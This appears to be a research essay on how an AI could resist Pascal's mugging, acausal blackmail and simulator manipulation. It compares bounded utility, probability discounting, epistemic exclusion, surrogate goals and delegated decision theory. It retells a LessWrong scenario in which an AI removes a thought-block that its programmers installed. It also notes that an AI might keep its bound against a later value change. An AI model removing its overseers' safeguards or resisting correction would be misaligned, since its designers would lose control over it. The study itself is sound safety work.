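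### Credible threats and likely simulations

A bound on utility limits the influence of improbable hypotheses, but a threatener might not be improbable. Suppose an AI expects a utility of 0.6, conceding would reduce this to 0.5, and a threatener could push it almost to −1. Refusing risks a loss of almost 1.6 to avoid a loss of 0.1. An AI that evaluates each threat separately will therefore concede if the threat's probability is above about 0.1/1.6, or 1/16.

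The threatener can't lower that figure by naming a larger harm. The bound also helps an AI that refuses by policy, because refusing is now the better policy if fewer than one threatener in 16 would threaten regardless of the policy. With unlimited harms, that threshold could be one in a trillion or lower. But a threatener who is 10% credible can still threaten the largest harm the bound allows.

Ignoring small probabilities may not stop a simulator, because under some ways of counting it can make its own scenario 99.999% likely by running enough copies of the AI. A bound on utility doesn't limit the number of copies. The bound also doesn't help an AI that has mistaken the simulator's characters for its programmers, because the AI will serve the wrong people whether or not its utility function is bounded.

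A bound can even make simulators more dangerous. Matolcsi's defence relied on the original AI having far more at stake than a copy. In the earlier example, the original had a billion units of value at stake and the copy had 1, and the AI was 99.999% sure of being a copy. If k is 1,000 units, the copy's choice is worth about 0.001 and the original's is worth almost 1. Weighted by probability, these become about 0.001 and 0.00001, so the AI acts as if it were a copy. The original's stakes outweigh the copy's only if k is above about 100,000. A limit low enough to stop muggers may therefore remove one of the better reasons for ignoring simulators.

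### Indifference near the limits

Kosonen illustrates a moral drawback of bounded utility with two bets on a fair coin. The first creates a large number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates a much larger number of happy lives on heads and gives two people headaches on tails. If k is 10 billion lives and the bets create 10¹² and 10¹⁵ lives, the extra lives in the second bet add about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to utility. If a headache is as bad as losing a millionth of a life, the extra headache subtracts about 10⁻¹⁶. The AI therefore chooses the first bet, giving up a 50% chance of nearly a quadrillion more happy lives to avoid a 50% chance of one more headache.

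The preference is worse near the lower limit. If the coin creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives somebody a lollipop on tails, a bounded agent may accept vastly more unhappy lives on heads in exchange for one more lollipop on tails. An AI that expected a terrible outcome would care little about how terrible it was.

Kosonen also shows that a bound conflicts with a principle many people would want an extrapolating AI to respect, that it should never choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody. If the good in the world is the sum of everyone's well-being, an AI that maximizes the expected value of a bounded function of that sum will sometimes violate this principle. Suppose that k is 10 and that a coin decides what two people get. In the first arrangement, both get 10 on heads and nothing on tails. In the second, one person gets 9.9 on heads and the other gets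 9.9 on tails. Each person would prefer the first, because an even chance of 10 is better than an even chance of 9.9. But the first has an expected utility of 0.5 × (1 − e⁻²), or about 0.43, and the second has 1 − e^(−0.99), or about 0.63, so the AI chooses the second.

A bounded agent's choices also depend on things it can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of very poor people could have only trivial value just because many great things happened long ago in remote galaxies. Their argument also applies to gambles. Suppose an AI can create forty times k happy lives if a very unlikely event happens, or a trillion times as many if a different event, a trillion times more likely, happens. Suppose also that a distant galaxy already contains forty times k happy lives in just those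 cases where the likelier event happens. Utility is then within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its limit in those cases, so the AI prefers the first option by a factor of more than 200,000, even though the second looks better in every way.

An AI that reasons about distant superintelligences will have beliefs about how much good exists in places it will never see. Anything that changes those beliefs could change the risks it takes on Earth.

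An agent with bounded utility can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that the past was just as good, though they can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. A bounded agent may prefer the second policy because, if the historians are right, total utility is already so close to its upper bound that further benefits add very little.

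### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any rule, including one designed to avoid both the muggings and these costs, must give up something that seems obviously right. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1% each time. Each trade looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below one in 10²¹, and dies that night.

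A theory is timid if, at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability. If a theory is not timid, a chain of trades, each an improvement, leads from a certain good to a vast payoff with a probability as small as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the final gamble must be better than the certain good. The theory is then reckless, meaning that it ranks an arbitrarily tiny chance of something vast enough above any certain good. A theory that is neither timid nor reckless must therefore be non-transitive.

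For an agent that maximizes expected utility, being timid about a good is the same as having an upper limit on its utility, and being reckless is the same as having no limit. With k set to 1,000 years, the formula above gives these values for the devil's tickets:

| Trades accepted | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.095 |
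| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.630 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The agent stops after four trades. It would refuse the fifth no matter how many years the devil offered instead of 100,000, because a ticket with that probability can be worth at most 0.995.

That seems reasonable for a person with 10,000 years ahead of them, but an argument by Beckstead and Thomas makes it harder to accept. Suppose that a raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might rank this at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Now suppose the machine is changed to save 10,000 lives in 99% of its runs and 999 in the other 1%. That is surely an improvement. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives in 99% of its runs and nobody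 in the rest. The raffle now offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, which the timid theory ranks no higher than the original raffle, even though every change was an improvement.

Recklessness looks no better. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. After each tails, everyone on Earth is tortured for fifty years, and the first heads brings an unimaginable number of happy planets. The chance of getting heads even once in 20 million tosses is far smaller than one in a googolplex, but Satan can always add enough planets that an agent with unbounded utility accepts every toss.

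Reckless agents also care only about infinite payoffs if they think such payoffs are possible. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants of ours who are nearly certain that nobody can ever achieve anything infinitely good. If they are reckless, they will still put almost all their resources into looking for a way to do it instead of building a utopia. Recklessness can even make a gamble better than each of its possible prizes, as in the St. Petersburg game. Whatever an agent won from such a gamble, it would want to exchange its winnings for another go.

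Some philosophers call recklessness "fanaticism", and Wilkinson defended it under that name in 2022. Beckstead and Thomas endorse none of the three options. They are not inclined to reject transitivity, though they think it fair for readers to become more confident in rejecting it. Rejecting transitivity would be dangerous for an AI, because an agent that accepted each of the devil's trades but preferred the first ticket to the last would pay him to start again.

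*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post about this paradox, suggests setting the theory aside when values are huge, as people did for most of history. That is sensible advice for someone who has other ways to decide. But an AI's designers would have to specify when it should set the theory aside and what it should do then, which amounts to choosing another rule.

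### Ignoring small probabilities

The most popular alternative to bounding utility is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however large the stakes. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and Monton revived it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton argues that people who maximize expected utility in cases like Pascal's mugging will, with high probability, needlessly end up poor and close to death.

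Ignoring small probabilities requires choosing a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet preferred one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion and thinks the right figure can vary from person to person. None of these thresholds stops every mugging. A story with a one in a quadrillion chance of being true is above Monton's threshold, so if utility is unbounded, the threatener can still win by naming a large enough harm.

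The rule also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Ten more years of happy life might count as one outcome with a probability of 1/2, or as countless slightly different outcomes that each fall below the threshold. Acausal blackmail raises the same difficulty. Suppose an AI considers 10 million possible threateners, each with a probability of one in 10¹⁷. Each falls below Monton's threshold, but their combined probability is one in 10 billion, far above it.

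Kosonen discusses treating outcomes with the same utility as the same outcome. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a version in which the agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the unlikely tails at both ends, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of division, but it makes the threshold absurdly important. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

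*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that the problem of division has no good solution, because any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore will either lead to fanatical choices of its own or make the agent's preferences cyclic.

Ignored probabilities can also add up. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If there are 100,000 systems, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, then under Buffon's threshold every operator should ignore that chance and save the small cost of firing. Yet if they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. An AI that made millions of separate decisions, or ran millions of copies of itself, could similarly cause a disaster by ignoring a tiny risk in each decision.

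Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that an agent who ignores unlikely possibilities is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something far worse.

The most discussed objection concerns money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one even though together they guarantee it a loss. In the simplest case, which is close to a money pump, an agent has a ticket that wins a wonderful prize with a probability just below the threshold, so it treats the ticket as worthless. It will pay a substantial fee to raise the probability to just above the threshold, even if the increase is only one part in a trillion and the seller gives up almost nothing.

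Kosonen describes a full money pump for agents that ignore whatever they know won't happen, and it also works on agents that ignore probabilities below a threshold. Ticket A pays a fortune if all seven lottery numbers are right, and ticket B pays a modest sum if at least five are right. The agent has ticket B and considers A worthless, because the chance of getting all seven is below its threshold. But if it learns that at least five are right, the chance of all seven will rise above the threshold, and it will want to swap B for A. The agent can foresee this, and by its present standards the swap would be a mistake. So it pays now to make sure that nobody offers the swap later, even though it could have kept B for free.

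Kosonen's *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024) examines how agents who ignore small probabilities might escape money pumps of this kind, and concludes that these pumps undermine the case for ignoring small probabilities. People often reply that an agent could look ahead, or make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* responds that some money pumps work even on agents who look ahead, and that sticking to a plan has its own problems once it is spelled out.

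An agent using UDT does stick to its plan, so it would keep ticket B and later refuse the swap without paying anyone. But UDT is hard to combine with a probability threshold for a different reason. UDT weighs worlds by their prior probability, and any world that matches a long series of observations has a tiny one. A hundred observations, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, reduce it to about 10⁻³⁰. If the AI ignores every world below Monton's threshold, it will conclude that nothing it does in its actual situation matters. It could apply the threshold after updating on what it has seen, but not updating is the feature of UDT that was supposed to resist threats.

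Bounded utility seems safer for an AI that others may try to exploit. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply a bound, and the usual money pumps exploit agents who violate them. The objections to bounds are mostly moral, which creates a special difficulty for an AI that is still extrapolating values.

### Who sets the bound

Utilitarians say the trillionth happy life adds as much value as the first, but others disagree. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit on value, because additional bad lives do not seem to become less bad as their number grows. The extrapolation is supposed to settle these questions, but a designer who builds in a bound answers part of them beforehand.

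Suppose designers fix k at 10 billion lives, but the idealized reasoners would have decided that every life counts equally. The AI will treat a future with a trillion lives as practically perfect. It will refuse a 0.1% risk to that future even if taking it would bring a thousand times as many lives. The designers will have made a milder version of the ancient Greeks' mistake of programming in their own values.

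Designers could limit the damage by applying the bound to the values that the reasoners settle on. If the reasoners assign an outcome the value V, the AI would maximize 1 − e^(−V/k), with the matching formula for negative values. A higher V always gives a higher utility, so the bound changes only the risks that the AI will take to get one outcome instead of another, not which of two certain outcomes it prefers. But attitudes to risk are moral matters too, as the lives and headaches show, and the designers would still have to choose k.

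The alternative is to let the reasoners decide whether value has a limit and where it lies. Nobody would then be imposing an answer on them. The trouble is that they may remain unsure. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show what follows if they handle moral uncertainty in the standard way. Suppose that each moral theory they take seriously ranks simple gambles by expected utility, and so do they. Suppose also that they never go against a preference on which all the theories agree. Their own utility function must then be a weighted sum,

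u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

in which every weight is positive. If any one of the theories has no upper limit, neither does the sum. As long as the theories agree that more of the good in question is better, the slightest confidence in an unbounded theory makes the reasoners reckless.

They could avoid this by handling moral uncertainty differently, for instance by following only the theory they find most plausible. Beckstead and Thomas mention that view and accept that one could read their result as an argument for such alternatives. An extrapolating AI would then depend on the reasoners finding the right alternative before recklessness distorted the rest of their deliberation.

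Even reasoners who settled firmly on a bound would not fully protect the AI, because it can only estimate their conclusion. Suppose that it is 99.9% sure that they chose a bounded function, and gives the remaining 0.1% to one that counts every life equally. Measured on a common scale on which one life is worth 1 in the unbounded function, a mugger with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ who promises 10⁴⁰ lives adds

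0.001 × 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁴⁰ = 10¹⁷

to the expected utility of paying. The AI pays, although it is almost certain that the people whose values it serves would have refused. Threateners would also have a reason to work on the reasoners, since an AI without a lower limit is easier to threaten.

An AI therefore seems to need some bound before it starts extrapolating, at least while it is unsure of the answer. It may be hard to make that bound temporary, so that the AI drops it if the reasoners reject it. An AI that judges the change by its bounded function will have reason to keep the bound, because it will expect its unbounded successor to gamble away a good future for a tiny chance of a vast one. If the designers instead order the AI to follow the reasoners' verdict regardless, a mugger has to influence the AI's estimate of that verdict.

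## Keeping distant agents out of the AI's reasoning, deflecting threats, and delegating the problem

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and bounded utility both require designers to get a difficult choice right before the AI starts. Designers could instead try to keep the AI from thinking about distant agents, give threats a harmless target, or leave the choice of decision theory to somebody wiser.

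### An AI that does not think about aliens

If an AI never models distant superintelligences, it can't work out what they demand, so a threatener that correctly predicted this would leave it alone. The AI would also be safe from probable environment hacking, because it would never suspect that a simulator was producing its evidence.

Arbital recommends this approach for the first advanced AI. Besides blackmail and simulators, it warns that an AI could model an alien civilization in so much detail that the model contained beings with moral claims of their own. Its main argument is that the ban would sacrifice very little, because no known task for a limited AI (one that carries out specific jobs for its users) requires thinking about distant superintelligences. However, according to the entry, such thoughts would come naturally to a capable AI, for instance if it wondered why people have never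 seen aliens.

Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* describes the general idea of building an AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only crudely, and does not want to model it better. According to the entry, nobody has investigated how to do this so that the exclusion lasts when the AI modifies itself. Excluding one part of reality is difficult because facts are connected. Suppose an AI must predict everything in the world except what is in your basement. Your electricity bills and shopping depend partly on what is down there, so the AI may build something that works as a model of the basement without being labeled as one. Similarly, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime would have trouble multiplying 3 by 111, because the result would show that it isn't.

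The entry adds that a partial exclusion might be enough in practice. That seems right for blackmail, since a threat is not worth making if the chance of a concession is below 1/11. The AI could know that aliens may exist, as long as it almost never worked out a particular demand in enough detail to concede to it. Simulators are harder to exclude, because even a vague belief that they are common might change the AI's view of its own situation.

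In the comments on Arbital's earlier entry, Christiano argued that the key question is whether an AI can judge its own robustness, a problem he thought developers would essentially have to solve anyway. On this view, a sophisticated AI would decide for itself which thoughts were safe, and an outside ban on thinking about distant agents would add little. But the AI might have to start thinking about such an agent to discover that doing so was dangerous.

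A LessWrong post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that the AI would remove the ban itself. In its story, an AI slightly smarter than its makers reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a mysterious bandit who may not be on Earth. The AI realizes that it can't be sure who its makers are either. It also notices a strange block whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences. Its programmers probably installed the block to protect it, but aliens who already control the AI might have installed it and be posing as its programmers. The AI cares about the real humans, so it feels obliged to rule this out and removes the block.

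The post's author would rather make the AI's "logical immune system" trustworthy, but has no idea how and admits to describing only one scenario. The scenario also assumes part of its conclusion, because the AI distrusts the block after suspecting distant superintelligences, which is the thought the block was supposed to prevent. The scenario is a good argument against a block that the AI can notice and reason about. The argument might not apply to a block that also hid its own traces, but such a block would run into the problem of the basement.

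Arbital's case for exclusion does not apply to an extrapolating AI, which has to predict what people would conclude after long reflection. People with centuries to think would surely wonder what other agents exist. An AI that can't model distant agents can't follow that reasoning, so it might assume that the reasoning doesn't affect their conclusions. In the earlier example, the AI gave a threatener a tenth of its resources once it put the probability that the reasoners had conceded above 1/6. If it were barred from modeling distant agents, it would act as if that probability were zero and keep everything. It would resist the threat only because it had misjudged the people whose conclusions it is supposed to follow. It would also miss any conclusions they reached for good reasons, such as that they have duties to distant beings.

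Designers could write the ban into the definition of the extrapolation, so that the idealized reasoners never consider distant agents. The AI could then predict the reasoners accurately. But the reasoners are supposed to be people who "knew more", so it would be strange to forbid them from ever asking whether other minds exist. A commenter in 2013 suggested a temporary ban, lasting until the reasoners felt ready to take up the subject. This would be easier to defend, but they would still have to face the threat later.

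Exclusion therefore makes most sense for a limited AI that people use before they attempt coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Such an AI could help with urgent dangers while people continued to study threats. This would gain time if the exclusion held, but nobody has shown that it would.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Another approach accepts that the AI may receive threats and tries to make them harmless if they are carried out. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who values money but values her life more. Because Bob might threaten to kill her unless she gives him her money, Alice adds a "surrogate goal": she now cares very strongly that nobody creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out this threat, he makes a useless platinum sphere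 but does not kill her.

In the running example, the AI loses 10 units if it concedes. If the threatener carries out the threat, the AI loses 50 and the threatener loses 1. Suppose the AI concedes half the time. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30. Now suppose the AI treats the sphere as being as bad as the threatened harm, and the threatener would also lose 1 by making the sphere. If the threatener threatens to make the sphere instead, the AI's expected loss by its original values is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The threatener expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 in either case, so it has no reason to oppose the change.

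A policy of refusing, by contrast, leaves threateners worse off. Baumann worries that they might punish an agent for adopting such a policy by harming what it originally cared about. But a surrogate goal doesn't prevent the loss of 10 when the AI concedes.

### What a surrogate goal needs

The threatener has to prefer threatening the surrogate goal. In the example it is indifferent, so it might still threaten the original goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, suggests setting up the surrogate so that the threatener loses slightly less by carrying out a surrogate threat than an equally persuasive real one. If the threatener loses 0.9 instead of 1 by making the sphere, its expected gain rises from 4.5 to 4.55. This also makes the AI a slightly better target, because threatening it is now worthwhile if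 it concedes more than about 8.3% of the time, instead of 9.1%. The AI could instead concede slightly less often to real threats, but this might lead to disaster if a threatener failed to notice the surrogate.

The threatener also has to believe that the AI really cares about the sphere. Convincing it might be easier in acausal blackmail than between people, because a distant superintelligence that can predict the AI can presumably see how the AI would respond to a threat against the sphere. If the superintelligence isn't convinced, it will threaten what people value, much as it would have without the surrogate.

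A threatener might target both the surrogate and what the AI actually values, to put more pressure on it. Baumann suggests making the surrogate unbounded, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger sphere instead. That conflicts with the defence against Pascal's mugging, because an AI with no limit on how much it dislikes spheres could give away all its resources to prevent a tiny chance of an astronomically large one, even though the sphere would be harmless.

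Nothing else about the AI's behaviour should change. An AI that spent its time looking for platinum spheres would neglect its real work, so Baumann chose something that almost never occurs. Alternatively, the AI could care about spheres only when somebody creates one to carry out a threat, but it would then need to distinguish threats from honest trades, which is already difficult.

Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it unchanged. Once Alice really fears the sphere, she has a reason to protect herself with yet another surrogate, or to stop caring about spheres so that nobody can use them against her. Baumann replies that she could also care about keeping her present goals, though he admits that it is unclear how to build this in. An agent using UDT would not need to change its goals, because it would respond to threats about spheres as if they were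 serious if that were the best policy by its original values.

In value extrapolation, a surrogate in the AI's goal may deflect threats against the AI, but a threatener who wants to influence the idealized reasoners will threaten what those reasoners care about. The reasoners start out as people, and Baumann notes that people can't easily give themselves a new goal. Even if they managed to treat surrogate threats as serious, they might still concede and write the concession into the AI's goal, in which case the surrogate would prevent the harm but not the lasting change to the AI's values.

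### Tests on language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. The surrogate goal was to avoid having money burned. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the normal one.

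Telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses, worked much better. So did a three-step method in which the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates it into a normal threat, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in.

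The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but no one made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices there by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. A simple instruction changed them by more than 10 points when the models could not reason before answering. The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, though GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation.

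These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the models could only give in or refuse. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until the researchers told them not to. The experiments also tested only the target's behaviour and had no threatener choosing which threat to make, so they provide no evidence that a threatener would switch to the surrogate.

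### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, as defined in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so nobody has to predict the outcome or agree on what would be fair.

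In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. A country can send an army or only its leader, and can demand the desert or hold back. If only one country sends an army, it defeats the other, so both normally send one. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war.

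| | Both demand | One demands | Neither demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| With armies | −3 each | 2 for it, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| With leaders, as the representatives count it | −3 each | 2 for it, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| With leaders, in reality | 1 each | 2 for it, 0 for the other | 1 each |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that a clash no longer causes a war. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's expected result rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities to see that the change is good for both.

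The argument assumes that representatives ignore options that are always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instruction depend on the other giving the same one, because a country that sends only its leader would lose to one that sends an army. Even under these assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm can decide this quickly for every large game.

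In the later paper *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study whether self-interested agents would adopt such arrangements. The agents submit programs that can read each other. These programs make the usual demands but switch to a less damaging outcome if the demands conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a half share, and the other, backed by a doomsday device, demands 80%. If they fail to agree, their programs could have both try to seize control without using the device. Under certain assumptions, each agent would choose such a program out of self-interest, and neither would end up worse off than if it had given in completely.

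The Center on Long-Term Risk regards some of those assumptions as unsettled. An agent that expects failed negotiations to do less damage may demand more, so others will want proof that it hasn't raised its demands. The agents may also prefer different safe improvements and have to bargain again over which to adopt. The proof that each would choose the arrangement assumes that they commit independently and can check what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances. The same organisation's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that being able to read each other's programs could also make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more tempting.

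Oesterheld pointed out another gap. A strategy can improve on an agent's default without being the best one available. An AI that sometimes concedes is better off with a surrogate goal, but it might do even better by refusing every threat. A surrogate goal is therefore most useful to designers who doubt that their AI will reliably refuse.

Other results depend on contact between the parties. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens, such as a promise to disarm. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), players can pay each other or sell a contract to an outsider. In one example, two players collide and lose 9 each if neither gives way, while every other outcome gives them a total of 6. They agree to decide the matter with a symbolic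 game. If neither gives way in it, they avoid the real collision, and the contract requires them to pay the outsider the 24 units this saves. If each player refuses to give way a sixth of the time, the contract is worth 24/36, or 2/3, to the outsider. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5⅓ to 6.

In tests on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes, payments made safe improvements much more common but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. But a distant superintelligence can't pay an AI on Earth, sell a contract to anyone here or check whether a promise is kept. The two would have to rely entirely on predicting each other's commitments, and the same kind of prediction makes acausal blackmail possible.

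### Leaving decision theory to wiser reasoners

Christiano argues in *Indirect decision theory* that designers may not need to choose a decision theory at all. Instead of choosing a rule for what would happen if the AI took each action, he proposes having idealized reflection judge the actions directly. He defines

U′(a) = how good he would judge action a to be after an idealized process of reflection.

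The AI then takes the action with the highest expected U′. People would settle the decision theory during the reflection, and the AI would only have to estimate what they would conclude. Christiano expects that the AI would behave sensibly while it was unsure, as a person would.

He admits this feels like cheating but thinks the feeling is an illusion. The AI still has to do all the difficult reasoning about consequences, but nobody has to commit to a philosophical definition beforehand. U′ may even be easier to define than a utility function over whole worlds, because actions are closer to ordinary life. The reflection would need to understand what each action leads to, but only as well as the AI does, because a consequence the AI can't foresee can't guide its choice.

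The proposal removes one choice, but the designers still have to tell the AI what to do while it is unsure whether reflection would favour refusing. Suppose the AI faces the standing threat. It rates conceding at −10 either way, and refusing at 0 if reflection would favour refusing and −50 if it wouldn't. If the AI is 70% sure that reflection would favour refusing, it gives refusing an expected rating of 0.3 × (−50) = −15, so it concedes. It would have to be more than 80% sure to refuse. If the threatened harm were 10 trillion instead of 50, it would have to be almost certain.

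The AI also needs a prior to estimate the verdict. Delegation doesn't protect against a simulator, which could mislead the AI about who is doing the reflecting, or a threatener, which could try to influence the reflection.

### Whether the correction arrives in time

The strongest objection to delegation is that it is circular, because the AI needs a good decision theory to survive until it has learned which one is good. An AI that starts with a bad one might give away its resources or rewrite its goal before it finishes reflecting. The sensible interim policy is usually to avoid anything irreversible, but a threatener can make that impossible by treating delay as a refusal. Agents in a commitment race would not wait for the AI to finish thinking either.

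The AI might also reject the correction. As in the retro-blackmail problem, an AI using causal decision theory (CDT) would see no reason to change how it responds to a threatener that copied its code long ago. It would become an improved CDT agent rather than one that uses UDT. The AI might not learn of its mistake from experience either, because each time it gives in to a threat, giving in looks better than the alternative it can see. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites work by Cooper and colleagues for the view that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves.

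Christiano's design deals well with part of this problem. The AI's goal would be to do whatever reflection recommends, so it would not judge UDT by the standards of CDT, and it would change its behaviour as soon as reflection favoured UDT. But the people doing the reflecting could have the same problem, since people who start with different attitudes might each end up satisfied with their own. Christiano also doubts that a capable AI would rate every possible action and pick the best. It may instead be a collection of parts organised around maximizing expected utility, and it is unclear whether U′ could take over that role. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker one than people often assume, and he is not convinced that an AI couldn't do that research itself.

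Whether a mistake is recoverable depends on what it changes. If the AI misjudges what reflection would recommend and takes a reversible action, it can undo the action once its estimate improves. If it hands a tenth of its resources to a threatener, it loses that tenth but can still use the rest well. If it changes its own goal, it won't want to undo the change, so recovery depends on people outside noticing while they can still intervene. If the idealized reasoners concede, even those people may not know what the answer should have been. Learning more later can't reverse harm that a threatener has already done.

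Designers can make some of these mistakes before the AI has considered any threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so a later AI might discover their value too late. In its example, developers sensibly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could prevent this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached, but they would have to add it before the war.
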